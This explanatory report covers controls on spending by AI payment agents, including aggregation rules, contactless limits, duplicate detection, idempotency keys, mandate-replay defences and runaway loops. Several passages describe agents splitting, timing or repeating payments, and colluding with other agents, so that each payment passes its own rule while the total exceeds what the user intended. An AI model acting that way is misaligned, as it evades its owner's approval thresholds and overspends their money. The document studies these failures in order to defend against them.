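US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Customers could easily avoid this requirement by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. So under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

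The rule counts cash paid in separately from cash taken out, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 does not trigger a report. Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. Deposits of $4,000 on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday therefore count as $12,000 on Monday. But the business day is a fixed window, so deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stay below the threshold on both days.

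Banks add up transactions both by the person who carries them out and by the person for whom they are carried out. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in his own account and later that day $6,000 in his employer's. Because the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must report the $11,000 total, even though the money has two owners.

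Whether a bank must add payments together often depends on whether it knows they are connected. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) considers a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two outlets of a money transfer firm on the same day. Neither outlet knows about the other transaction, but the firm knows about both, so it must file the report. If the firm's records had not connected the two, it would not have had the knowledge that triggers the duty to add them up.

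Without this condition, a bank could break the rule by failing to add up transactions it had no way of connecting. But the condition also makes the total depend on how well the bank links its records, so a bank that kept each branch's records separate might rarely have to add anything. The rule limits this problem by treating all of a bank's domestic branches, and any facility that holds their records, as one institution.

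A counter for AI agents depends on records in the same way. If a company runs three payment programs with separate databases, each program has only its own payment records, like a single outlet, and no part of the company has the combined records that the firm has. The company can fix this with one ledger that every program must update before it pays. It also has an advantage over a bank, because it issues the agents' credentials and can record from the start which agents belong together.

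A total above $10,000 triggers a report but does not stop the transaction. If a bank wrongly combines two people's deposits, it files an unnecessary report, but nobody's money is delayed. A company that used the same grouping to block payments would delay a supplier's payment each time it made that mistake.

### When splitting is an offence

Someone can evade a daily total by spreading cash over several days or banks, so US law also prohibits structuring, which means splitting transactions to evade the report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, explains that structuring can involve one or more banks, one or more days, and people acting alone or together. The cash need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. FindLaw gives the maximum prison sentence as five years, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the splitting is part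 of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

Structuring has no time window, but the offence depends on the customer's purpose. FFIEC warns bank staff not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. They should first look at the account's history and other information about the customer. The daily count is exact and takes little work, but it is easy to avoid. Looking for structuring covers payments that the count misses, but someone has to investigate them.

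A rule that depends on why a bill was split works badly for AI agents. An agent may split a bill into smaller payments only to complete its task, as Citigroup's staff did with a share order in 2018, but the company still loses its chance to review the bill. The company's own rule for grouping payments should therefore apply to the total, and any later investigation can consider the motive.

This structuring law applies to cash and the reports on it, so an agent that splits an electronic supplier payment to avoid its employer's approval threshold does not commit this offence. Banks must still watch for other kinds of suspicious transfers. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* notes that US anti-money-laundering duties do not exempt agents. KPMG expects agents to break activity into thousands of small steps around the clock, which would strain thresholds that banks set for human customers. It advises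 banks to look for "micro-structuring", or many small transfers just below a threshold, but to distinguish it from legitimate automation. An agent that shops around for the best price can also produce a burst of small purchases. The article is a consultancy's forecast and advice, and gives no data on how often either pattern occurs.

The $10,000 threshold was still in force in September 2026, although politicians in both chambers wanted to raise it. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained to FinCEN that its proposed reform of anti-money-laundering programmes left the thresholds unchanged. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the committee on 15 September that his department was working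 on increases that would account for how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires certain money transfer and currency exchange businesses there to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. Because the order expires, FinCEN has to reconsider the exception, a safeguard that Citigroup's loosened price control lacked.

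### Contactless cards

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The payer must provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a card) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Article 11 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip this for a contactless payment of up to €50 in a shop if either the card's contactless payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €150 or there have been no more than five of them.

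The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirms in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that a bank can choose which condition to apply. The choice changes how much a thief could spend with a stolen card.

| Size of each payment | Allowed by the €150 limit | Allowed by the five-payment limit |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | 3 payments, €150 | 5 payments, €250 |
| €10 | 15 payments, €150 | 5 payments, €50 |

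The count version permits €250 because it does not cap the total. Its worst case is the number of payments allowed multiplied by the largest payment allowed. It also interrupts a customer who buys a sixth coffee, while the €150 version would not. The EBA says it may be preferable for a bank to pick one version at the outset, but also lets the bank decide for each transaction. A bank that always used the more generous version would let through every pattern in the table, much as an agent with several spending policies can use whichever one allows the payment.

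The regulation's €150 condition refers to the amount of "previous" contactless payments. Read literally, this excludes the current payment, so after three payments of €50, a fourth would still pass and bring the total to €200. The EBA's answer instead refers to the sum of all payments made without authentication, and the table follows that reading. A specification for an agent's limit should state that the total includes the payment being checked, or two programmers may build limits that differ by one payment.

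The contactless counter returns to zero only when the cardholder authenticates, whether that happens after an hour or a month. A company could similarly let an agent spend up to $50,000 between reviews by a person. The total would then never build up unseen for long, but a reviewer who approved the spending without reading the details would give a faulty agent another $50,000 each time.

Two later amendments to the EU regulation left these amounts unchanged in the consolidated text of September 2023. The UK inherited the same structure and raised the limits. The FCA's *PS21/2* gives the earlier UK limits as £45 per payment and either £130 in total or five payments. The FCA understood that card issuers generally used the total. The FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* gives the later limits as £100 per payment and £300 in total. At £100 per payment, the five-payment limit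 would have allowed £500.

A bank might still prefer to limit the total spent rather than the number of payments. The average UK contactless payment is just under £18, according to Which?'s *Contactless £100 cap ending*. At that size, a £300 limit allows at least 16 payments between PIN checks, while a five-payment limit allows about £90 of spending. The five-payment limit would therefore inconvenience honest customers more often, and it would let a thief who makes big purchases steal more.

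On 19 March 2026 the UK replaced the fixed limits with a test of risk. Saunders (2026), in *Contactless Payments*, explains that a bank must not demand strong authentication for a contactless payment in a shop that it has reasonably assessed as low risk. In making that assessment, the bank may consider the running total and the number of recent payments, among other facts, and it may still set its own limits. This lets a bank treat an unusual customer sensibly, but the rule no longer guarantees a maximum loss, which now depends on the bank's own limits and its ability to recognise fraud.

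None of the 13 UK card providers that Which? contacted had immediate plans to use their new freedom to raise or remove the £100 limit on a single contactless payment. The banks' trade association attributed this to a lack of widespread customer demand, according to City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers*. Contactless fraud cost 1.2p per £100 spent in the first half of 2025, compared with 6.9p for card fraud as a whole, although contactless fraud had risen 27 percent in a year. Those losses occurred while the limits were compulsory, so they do not show that banks could safely remove the limits.

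### Whose payments to add up

The same payments can produce different totals depending on how they are grouped. In FinCEN's example of the two outlets, the customer pays in $14,000. Suppose two people each collect $7,000 of it in cash. The sender's total is above $10,000, but neither recipient's is. FinCEN requires both calculations, one for cash in and one for cash out. A company can likewise run several counters on every payment and hold the payment if any counter is over its limit.

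| Grouping key | What it adds up | What it can miss | Honest activity it can hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | All payments by one agent | Another agent with its own limit | A busy agent at the end of the month |
| Owner | Payments by all agents of one person or company | An owner recorded under several names | Departments with unrelated work that share the limit |
| Payee | Payments to one supplier, whichever account receives them | Connected suppliers that look separate | Routine orders by many branches from one wholesaler |
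| Plan | Payments for one purchase or project | Payments with the wrong project label | A large project with many genuine stages |

A company with five invoice agents, each with a daily limit of $50,000, can lose $250,000 in a day if all five go wrong. Contactless cards have the same weakness. The EBA decided in *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* that a plastic card and its digital version on a phone need separate counters, even when both draw on one account. A payer using both can therefore spend €300 without strong authentication if the limit is on the total value, or €500 if it is on the number of payments. For small online payments, by contrast, the limits in Article 16 of the EU regulation cover everything the payer has initiated.

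The person who asked the EBA the question gave a good argument for separate counters. If all devices shared one counter, strong authentication on any of them would reset it, so a thief with a stolen card would get a new allowance each time the owner authenticated a payment on a phone. A group of AI agents could fail in the same way if a person's approval of one agent's work reset a counter that a hijacked agent also used. To avoid this, the company can let each approval reset only the counter of the agent concerned, and keep a total across all the owner's agents that falls only as time passes.

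FinCEN's approach to companies with a common owner is one way to decide which payments to add together. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, but a bank can find otherwise if, for example, they share staff and an address, or one business's account repeatedly pays another's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank reports $11,000. The opposite presumption makes more sense for several agents of one company, because they spend the same employer's money and may run on the same model with the same fault. Their payments should count together unless the company has a reason to separate them.

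Payees need similar treatment. A supplier may have a bank account for each of its divisions, and a counter that groups payments by account would keep a separate total for each one. The company can instead group payments by the supplier's tax number or its entry in a verified supplier list. The agent should not be able to add entries to that list, because each new entry would start with a total of zero.

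Adding up payments by agent, owner or payee may still not reveal that several payments belong to one project. Suppose a company asks its software to refurbish an office. One agent buys furniture for $9,000, a second hires builders for $9,500 and a third orders equipment for $9,800. The project costs $28,300, but no single payment, agent total or supplier total reaches the $10,000 approval threshold. An owner-wide daily limit of $50,000 would not stop the payments either. To catch this, the software that divides up the work has to attach the same project number to every payment, and the counter has to apply the threshold to the total for that number.

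EU payment law already lets a payer approve such a plan as a whole. Under Article 5 of the regulation, when a payer consents to a batch of online payments, the authentication code must be specific to the batch's total and its named payees. Any change to the amount or the payees invalidates the code. If the manager approved the refurbishment this way, an agent could not add a fourth supplier or another $5,000 without asking again. This works only if someone knows the total and the payees in advance. Google's payment protocol for agents, which a later section describes, instead attaches a budget to a single mandate.

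### Valid payments that exceed the user's intention

In their survey of blockchain payments, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a general weakness in how agents get permission to spend. An agent can repeat payments, split them into smaller amounts or time them so that each one satisfies every rule that applies to it, while the sequence breaks the boundary the user intended. Colluding agents can also divide the payments among themselves so that each agent stays within its own rules. According to the survey, reputation scores and deposits that agents forfeit for bad behaviour provide warnings but do not ensure that the combined result is correct.

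Part of the problem is that users give permission in advance. A user might authorise an agent to buy data for a research project at up to $20 per purchase. Two months later the project has ended, but the permission still works and nobody has reconsidered the purpose or the accumulated cost. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues distinguish formal permission from what the user would approve. A cumulative limit caps how much the agent can spend on purchases that are permitted but that the user would not approve. An expiry date on the permission would help to prevent those purchases.

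The survey criticises existing controls too broadly. It states that authorisation policies do not capture cumulative spending, yet it also lists spending totals and rate limits among the policies that some programmable wallets can check. A wallet with such a policy catches a single agent that repeats a valid payment. The criticism holds much better for payments spread over several wallets, each with its own counter. The survey analyses published designs and does not measure how often agents overspend in either of these ways.

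Its proposed remedy is to judge an agent by its past behaviour, including how much it has spent, how often it transacts and with whom, and to tighten or revoke its permissions when that behaviour changes. This requires a reliable record of who is responsible for each agent. Zhang and colleagues observe that a system can verify a cryptographic key without knowing which person or company is responsible for its use. One owner with ten keys may then look like ten owners and get ten separate limits instead of one.

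### The cost of wide grouping

Grouping payments as widely as possible catches a great deal of honest activity. Suppose a company has 12 branches, and an agent at each one orders $1,200 of supplies a day from the same wholesaler. The orders total $14,400 a day when grouped by payee, so a $10,000 approval threshold would require a person to review routine purchases every day. Reviewers who see the same harmless alert each morning may stop reading it, as Citigroup's traders may have done with their warnings. Banks face the same difficulty, and FinCEN tells them not to automatically add up the transactions of separate businesses just because one person owns those businesses.

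It is safer for the company to keep the wide group and base its threshold on normal spending than to exempt the wholesaler, because an exemption would let an agent send the wholesaler any amount. With a threshold of $20,000 a day for this wholesaler, the usual $14,400 of orders would pass without review. A second set of the same orders would be stopped partway through, because the full total would be $28,800.

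## Santander's double payments and how duplicates are caught

On 25 December 2021, Santander UK sent about 75,000 payments twice. The duplicates, sent on behalf of about 2,000 business customers, totalled £130 million (about $175 million), according to Harty's *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (2021). They included regular and one-off payments, and possibly wages and supplier bills, according to CTV News' *U.K. bank mistakenly pays out 130M pounds on Christmas Day*. The duplicates averaged about £1,700 each, so checking the size of each payment would have revealed nothing unusual.

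Santander UK's *Quarterly Management Statement* for the end of 2021 attributes the duplicates to "a system scheduling issue". The bank told reporters that it had quickly found and fixed the fault. Neither statement explains why the scheduler repeated the payments or why no check stopped them.

The duplicate payments came out of Santander's own reserves, so its business customers lost no money, but the error still caused some of them distress over Christmas. A payroll manager told the BBC they thought they had paid out hundreds of thousands by mistake, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The manager also said Santander had not told customers how to explain the second payment to staff or how staff should repay it.

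### Getting the money back

Many of the recipients had accounts at other banks, including Barclays, HSBC and NatWest, so Santander could not recover the money by correcting its own books. One bank told The Times that it would be reluctant to take money back if this pushed a customer into overdraft. By 29 December Santander had recovered some of the money and was discussing the rest with Pay UK, which runs the country's main payment systems.

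Santander said it was using the "bank error recovery process". *Credit payment recovery*, a guide by the UK bank Griffin, explains that under the industry procedure the recipient has 15 working days to dispute a claim, and the banks must finish within 20. The banks promise only their best endeavours, so the sender may not get everything back. Santander recovered most of the £130 million, and its quarterly statement describes the amounts still outstanding as "non-material".

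Citigroup had more trouble in August 2020, when it meant to send $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent about $900 million. Banking Dive reports that the lenders returned about $385 million and that Citigroup sued. Citigroup had only 315 creditors to pursue, compared with Santander's 75,000 recipients.

A company whose agent pays an invoice twice is in a weaker position than Santander's customers. At the bank Griffin, for example, a customer gets a same-day refund if the bank made the mistake, and keeps it even if the claim to recover the payment fails. If the customer made the mistake, Griffin passes on the claim but doesn't promise a refund, so the company has to wait for the money and may never get it back.

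### A request sent twice

A cumulative limit would have been a poor defence against Santander's error. The average business customer had £65,000 of payments repeated. If that customer had a daily limit of £100,000, the first run would have left £35,000 available, enough for more than half of the second run to go out. A duplicate check can stop the first repeated payment if it identifies it as a repeat.

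Repeats are easiest to recognise when software resends the same request, usually after a timeout, when no reply arrives within the expected time. The software cannot determine whether the original request never arrived, is still in progress or has succeeded. It may therefore pay the supplier twice if it retries, or leave the supplier unpaid if it doesn't.

An idempotency key makes the second attempt safe. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a common format for these keys to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft was due to expire in April 2026 unless updated, but it lists several payment companies that already used such keys, including Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay. The table shows how the draft's rules apply to a payment of $1,800.

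| What happens | Key and amount sent | What the server does | Payments made so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software sends the first request | A, $1,800 | Starts the payment | 0 |
| The software tries again too soon | A, $1,800 | Refuses, because the first request is still in progress | 0 |
| The payment succeeds but the reply gets lost | None | Stores the result under key A | 1 |
| The software tries again after the timeout | A, $1,800 | Returns the stored result | 1 |
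| The model composes a fresh request | B, $1,800 | Makes another payment | 2 |
| The software uses the old key for a new amount | A, $1,850 | Rejects the request as a misuse of key A | 2 |

The server can detect the changed amount in the last row by computing a fingerprint of each request, a short code derived from its contents. The fingerprint doesn't help in the row above, because the server treats a new key as a request for a new payment.

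Conventional software can keep the key in memory and send it again, but a language model may have no record of its first attempt. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for the tools that agents use, lists three reasons why a model might repeat an action: a timeout, an ambiguous result, and the loss of earlier text when a task exceeds what the model can read at once. In the last case, the model writes the request as if it were the first, and a program that creates a key for every request will give the repeat a new key.

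A model may not reuse a valid key even when it has one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested OpenAI models on four synthetic software-engineering tasks in which a tool call had timed out. The models had a valid key but were also offered an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was called an "Alternative key string". Other phrasings of each kind produced a similar gap (27 of 120 against 113 of 120). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. The tasks did not involve payments, but it would be unwise to let a model choose the key for a payment when the wording of a label can change its choice.

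Software outside the model can work out the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses this formula:

key = hash(agent, type of action, contents of the request, time period)

A hash function turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always produce the same code, so the software can rebuild the key even if the model has no record of the first attempt. But a small change in any input produces a different key. If the time period is an hour, a request at 10:59 and a retry at 11:01 get different keys, much as payments on either side of midnight count toward different days' limits. The key also changes if the model writes "Invoice 471" the first time and "Inv. 471" the second.

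*Agent-First Tool API* avoids the wording problem by computing the key only from selected fields, such as the payee and the invoice number. By default it remembers each key for 24 hours, so an agent that retries after a weekend could still pay twice. For invoices, a company can do better by creating one key when it first records the invoice and storing the two together. The payment software then attaches that key to every attempt. Jena and Dalal's rules also let servers delete old keys, so the software must check the payment's status before retrying an old request.

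Some services ignore keys. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of repeated actions by agents, describes a tool that posts to four social networks, only one of which honours the key. On another, a new post can take three minutes to appear in the list of recent posts, so an agent that checks after one minute may wrongly conclude that the first attempt failed. A bank's list of payments could lag in the same way. The study's written rules require agents to wait out any such delay and to refer the matter to a person if they still cannot confirm what happened. *Verified Tool Calls* also checks the outcome before retrying when a service does not support keys. It acknowledges that simultaneous retries could still produce a duplicate, since each may find no earlier payment and go ahead.

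A key also protects only the steps that carry it. If a scheduler turns one instruction into two payment orders and gives each its own key, every later system will accept both.

### One invoice, two requests

An agent can also pay the same debt twice through two separate requests, each with its own valid key. A supplier may e-mail an invoice and then send a reminder with another copy attached, or two agents may each pick up the same invoice from different inboxes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, agents paid again about half the time when a seller asked for a second payment. To catch these duplicates, companies usually compare the payee, amount, date and reference number.

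Suppose a company has paid Harlow Paper Ltd $1,800 for invoice 0471, dated 3 March. An exact check flags a new request only if the payee, amount, invoice number and date are all identical. An approximate check might treat "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same, and allow a difference of 2 percent in the amount, seven days in the date and two characters in the invoice number.

| New request, also for $1,800 and dated 3 March | What it really is | Exact check | Approximate check |
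|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Paper Ltd, invoice 0471 | The same invoice | Flags it | Flags it |
| Harlow Paper Limited, invoice 471 | The same invoice, recorded differently | Misses it | Flags it |
| Harlow Paper Ltd, invoice 0417 | The same invoice, with two digits swapped | Misses it | Flags it |
| Harlow Paper Ltd, invoice 0472 | A new invoice for a second delivery | Lets it through | Flags it by mistake |

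Tightening the approximate check would not fix the last row. The genuine invoice 0472 differs from 0471 by one digit, while the mistyped 0417 differs by two. Any rule that catches the mistyped duplicate by counting differing digits will also stop the genuine invoice. The company needs other evidence, such as its records of orders and deliveries. If it ordered and received one batch of paper, it owes for only one invoice, even if the second has a different number.

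Duplicate rent payments are harder to catch, because a company pays the same landlord the same amount every month and there may be no invoice number. A check that looks back 35 days and compares only payee and amount would flag every payment after the first. The company can instead record which month each payment covers and allow only one payment for that month. Exempting the landlord from the check would also stop the false alarms, but it would let double payments through.

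The month a payment covers is a better test for duplicates than the date it was made. Suppose a company pays rent on the first of each month, or early when the first falls on a weekend. In 2026 it would pay July's rent on Wednesday 1 July and August's on Friday 31 July, because 1 August is a Saturday. Both payments are made in July, but neither is a duplicate because they cover different months.

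Brokers have the same difficulty with repeated orders, but an invoice agent works from documents that usually identify the debt. The company should require the agent to attach the invoice number or rental period to each request, and should check that reference against the company's own records. Otherwise, a duplicate would go undetected if the agent invented a new reference for an old invoice.

### Why most alarms are false

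Duplicates are rare, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments and 10 of them are duplicates. Its check finds 95 percent of the duplicates and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other payments. It will catch 9 or 10 duplicates and hold up about 500 legitimate payments, so about one alarm in 54 will be real.

The general formula uses p for the share of payments that are duplicates, d for the share of duplicates that the check finds, and f for the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags:

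share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on how common duplicates are. The next table keeps d at 95 percent and f at 0.5 percent.

| Duplicates in 100,000 payments | Duplicates found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 495 | 66% |

A check with 98 percent false alarms may still be worth having. If a person takes five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing all the alarms for the first row, which has 10 duplicates, takes about 42 hours. At $1,800 a payment, the check prevents about $17,000 of double payments, although some suppliers would have returned the money anyway. It also delays about $900,000 of legitimate payments until someone reviews them. The larger danger is that reviewers get used to false alarms and approve real duplicates too.

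Reducing false alarms can be worth missing a few more duplicates. If a stricter check found only 80 percent of the duplicates but wrongly flagged just 0.05 percent of the other payments, it would catch 8 duplicates and raise about 50 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in seven would be real, and reviewers would have far less to read. The company could apply the strict check to small payments and keep the broader check for large ones, where a missed duplicate costs more.

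An idempotency key does not have this problem when the software uses it correctly. If the same request arrives again, the server returns the result of the first attempt instead of carrying out the request a second time, so nobody has to review the repeat. An approximate match is weaker evidence, so it should only hold the payment for a person to review.

Rare single duplicates are also much harder to spot than a mass failure like Santander's. A check with the same accuracy would have flagged about 71,000 of the 75,000 repeated payments, but only about 375 of the same number of legitimate ones. A circuit breaker could therefore stop the whole batch once the share of matches rose far above normal, say to 5 percent, without anyone examining the matches one by one.

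### Using the same authorisation twice

Agents that shop for people can repeat an authorisation as well as a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which a later section describes, uses mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) point out that the protocol's checks on a mandate's signature and expiry date do not show whether someone has already used it. They describe four threats.

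| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Replay in the same context | An attacker or a faulty scheduler submits a valid mandate again for the same purchase |
| Replay in a different context | Someone uses a valid mandate for another task or merchant |
| Misuse after a leak | Details of a mandate reach outsiders, who replay or redirect it |
| Replay from monitoring records | Someone copies a mandate from a system's logs and submits it again |

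Their defence is a program between the agent and the merchant's payment system. It checks the signature and the mandate's age, then computes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action. If the hash differs from the one in the signed mandate, the program rejects the request. A mandate for one merchant therefore fails at another, even though its signature is valid.

The program then checks whether it has already recorded the mandate's nonce, a unique value that it accepts only once. It checks and records the nonce in a single indivisible step, so if two copies of a mandate arrive at the same moment, it rejects whichever it processes second.

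Lan and colleagues tested this program on simulated agents and a mock merchant, and compared it with a basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry. They tried replays in the same context, replays in a different context and attempts to redirect a payment. The basic verifier stopped none of the attacks and the full program stopped all of them. They also reported no false alarms in the test of leaked mandates, which had a sample of 5,000. The nonce check alone stopped only replays in the same context, and the context check alone stopped only the other two attacks.

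Perfect scores are less surprising than they would be for a fraud detector, because each attack broke a rule that the program checks directly, and a correct program should stop every one. The test supports the design and the code, but it does not measure how often such attacks occur or how the program performs in a real payment network.

The delay was small, with verification averaging about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. In a separate breakdown, verification took 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 for the signature check that the basic verifier also needs. The two new checks therefore added about 1.2 milliseconds.

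The memory estimate is less convincing. The researchers report a peak of about 12 megabytes even when the program kept each nonce for 300 seconds, but that test lasted only 10 seconds and could produce at most 100,000 nonces. At the same rate, a program that ran continuously and kept nonces for 60 seconds would hold 600,000, which would take about 72 megabytes. A server can easily handle that, but the program must keep each nonce for as long as its mandate remains valid, which would be days if a user signed a mandate on Monday for a purchase on Friday.

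The design can also block a legitimate retry. The program uses up the nonce before it forwards the payment, so if the merchant's system then fails, it rejects a second attempt as a replay. The absence of false alarms in the test does not rule this out, because the researchers class repeated submission as a threat even when a faulty scheduler causes it. Storing the payment's result with the nonce, as servers do with idempotency keys, would let the program report to the agent whether the payment succeeded.

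Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot stop an agent that someone has tricked into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. The program would also accept two mandates for the same invoice because each has its own nonce, so the company would still have to compare the invoices.

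## Runaway loops and circuit breakers

A duplicate check can block a second payment of the same invoice, but it doesn't stop the agent, which may keep changing details and resubmitting the request until something else stops it. Most of the public evidence on such loops concerns computing costs, because companies pay for every call to a language model and developers often complain in public about unexpected bills. These bills are tiny compared with a day of supplier payments, but an agent that repeats a failed search all night could repeat a payment in the same way.

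### A catalogue of 63 overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agent software overspent on computing. The cases come from public bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and cover 21 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. Khan chose well-known projects that had either a budget setting or a bug report about an overrun, then searched their reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates: the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that the frameworks' developers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

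Khan's first search covered projects already known to have these failures, so it can't show how often they occur. Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects, chosen without the budget keywords, and found possible cases in 12. This doesn't show how often agents overspend either, because only one person classified the reports and a single report was enough for a project to count.

A second rater independently labelled each entry in the main catalogue as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. The two raters agreed in 101 of 113 comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.837, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The labels are therefore reliable, but the figure of 63 is not based on them. Khan separately sorted the entries into confirmed overruns and other groups, and the published data have no single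 column for recounting them.

Khan also divides the 110 entries into eight mechanisms. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by difficulty seeing what an agent has spent, with 22. In 13 entries, the text the model had to read kept growing, and 12 concern frameworks with no working budget control. Another 11 concern sub-agents, which handle parts of an agent's task. The rest involve stored data, images and settings that the software ignored. The raters agreed much less about these groups, with a kappa of 0.44, partly because one fault can belong to two of them. For example, if software ignores a retry limit, the fault is both an ignored setting and a retry loop. The counts show that these faults recur, but they aren't reliable enough to rank them.

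The largest loss in the catalogue, which accounts for most of the total, is about $2,150 in unintended spending reported by one user of Danswer. A loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cost one user $235 in four days, and the developers fixed the fault within two days of the report. A second report of the same kind of loop in Claude Code refers to at least ten more. In the Mastra framework, a model that kept notes on an agent's work took in up to 2 million tokens in one call. Providers charge by the token, which is a short piece of text.

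Khan found no case in which a control had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it. This is to be expected, because the cases came from bug reports, which people rarely file when a control works.

### How an agent gets into a loop

Suppose an agent has to pay Harlow Paper $1,800 for invoice 0471, and the payment tool returns the error "reference not recognised". A loop can develop in four steps.

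1. The software passes the error to the model as text and asks for the next action. The error does not stop the program, as it might in conventional software.
2. The model tries again with different wording, such as "Invoice 471". A check that looks for identical requests treats this as a new one.
3. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of the task gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out the failed attempts, the model starts again from the first.
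4. The program runs until the model declares the task finished. The invoice still appears unpaid, so the model never does.

If the payment really failed, the company loses only computing time, but if it went through and only the reply was wrong, each reworded request could pay Harlow Paper again.

Two users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, have described the third step. In *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, a user reports that an agent ran for over three hours, forgetting its earlier work after each compaction and rereading the same files. Changing the prompt or the model didn't help. *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop* describes a user who asked for a fairly small change and lost a week's allowance overnight. Nobody has verified either account, but both match the pattern Khan found in the reports about Claude Code.

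According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now stops automatically in one version of this fault. It gives an error if a file or a tool's output refills the context window immediately after compaction several times in a row. The stop is triggered by lack of progress rather than spending, so it can work early. An agent that did an hour of useless work between compactions would probably not trigger it.

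Each retry also tends to cost more than the last. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, explains in a tutorial that the model rereads every earlier attempt before it makes a new one. If each attempt adds 100 tokens, attempt number n reads 100n tokens, and the total for n attempts is:

100 × n(n + 1) / 2

Ten attempts use 5,500 tokens and a hundred use 505,000, so ten times as many attempts cost about 92 times as much. Providers may charge less for text the model has recently processed (Khan mentions a tenth of the normal price at Anthropic), which slows the growth in cost. Compaction also resets that growth. Spending in a payment loop doesn't accelerate this way, because the fortieth payment of $9,500 costs the same as the first, so a control that looks for accelerating spending could miss the loop.

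### Sub-agents that share a counter

Loops are worse when several sub-agents run at once, because they can all spend the same remaining budget. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that each made one call to a language model. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), or 69 in total.

In the unprotected design, each of the three sub-agents checked a shared counter, called the model and recorded the cost only after the reply. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three went ahead and exceeded the cap of 60. The other designs set aside 31 units, a deliberately high estimate, before each call.

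| Design | Cap | Runs over the cap | Sub-agents allowed to proceed | Average spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, unprotected | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Separate budgets, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate budgets, in Rust | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

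The table's four protected rows cover only three designs because Khan ran the separate-budget design at two caps. The last row used a much shorter prompt, so its low spending doesn't indicate a better design.

A lock makes the sub-agents take turns. With a cap of 60 units, the first reserves 31, which leaves too few for the second, so its request is rejected. With separate budgets, each of the three sub-agents gets a third of the cap. A cap of 60 gives each one 20 units, less than the estimate of 31, so none of them does any work. A cap of 100 gives each about 33, and all three finish.

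Khan's own contribution is the version with separate budgets, written in the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or spends it after giving it away, and it rejected all three of Khan's attempts to write the unprotected design in this system. Khan acknowledges that an ordinary counter with a correct lock kept to the cap just as well, so the advantage is protection against a programmer who forgets the lock.

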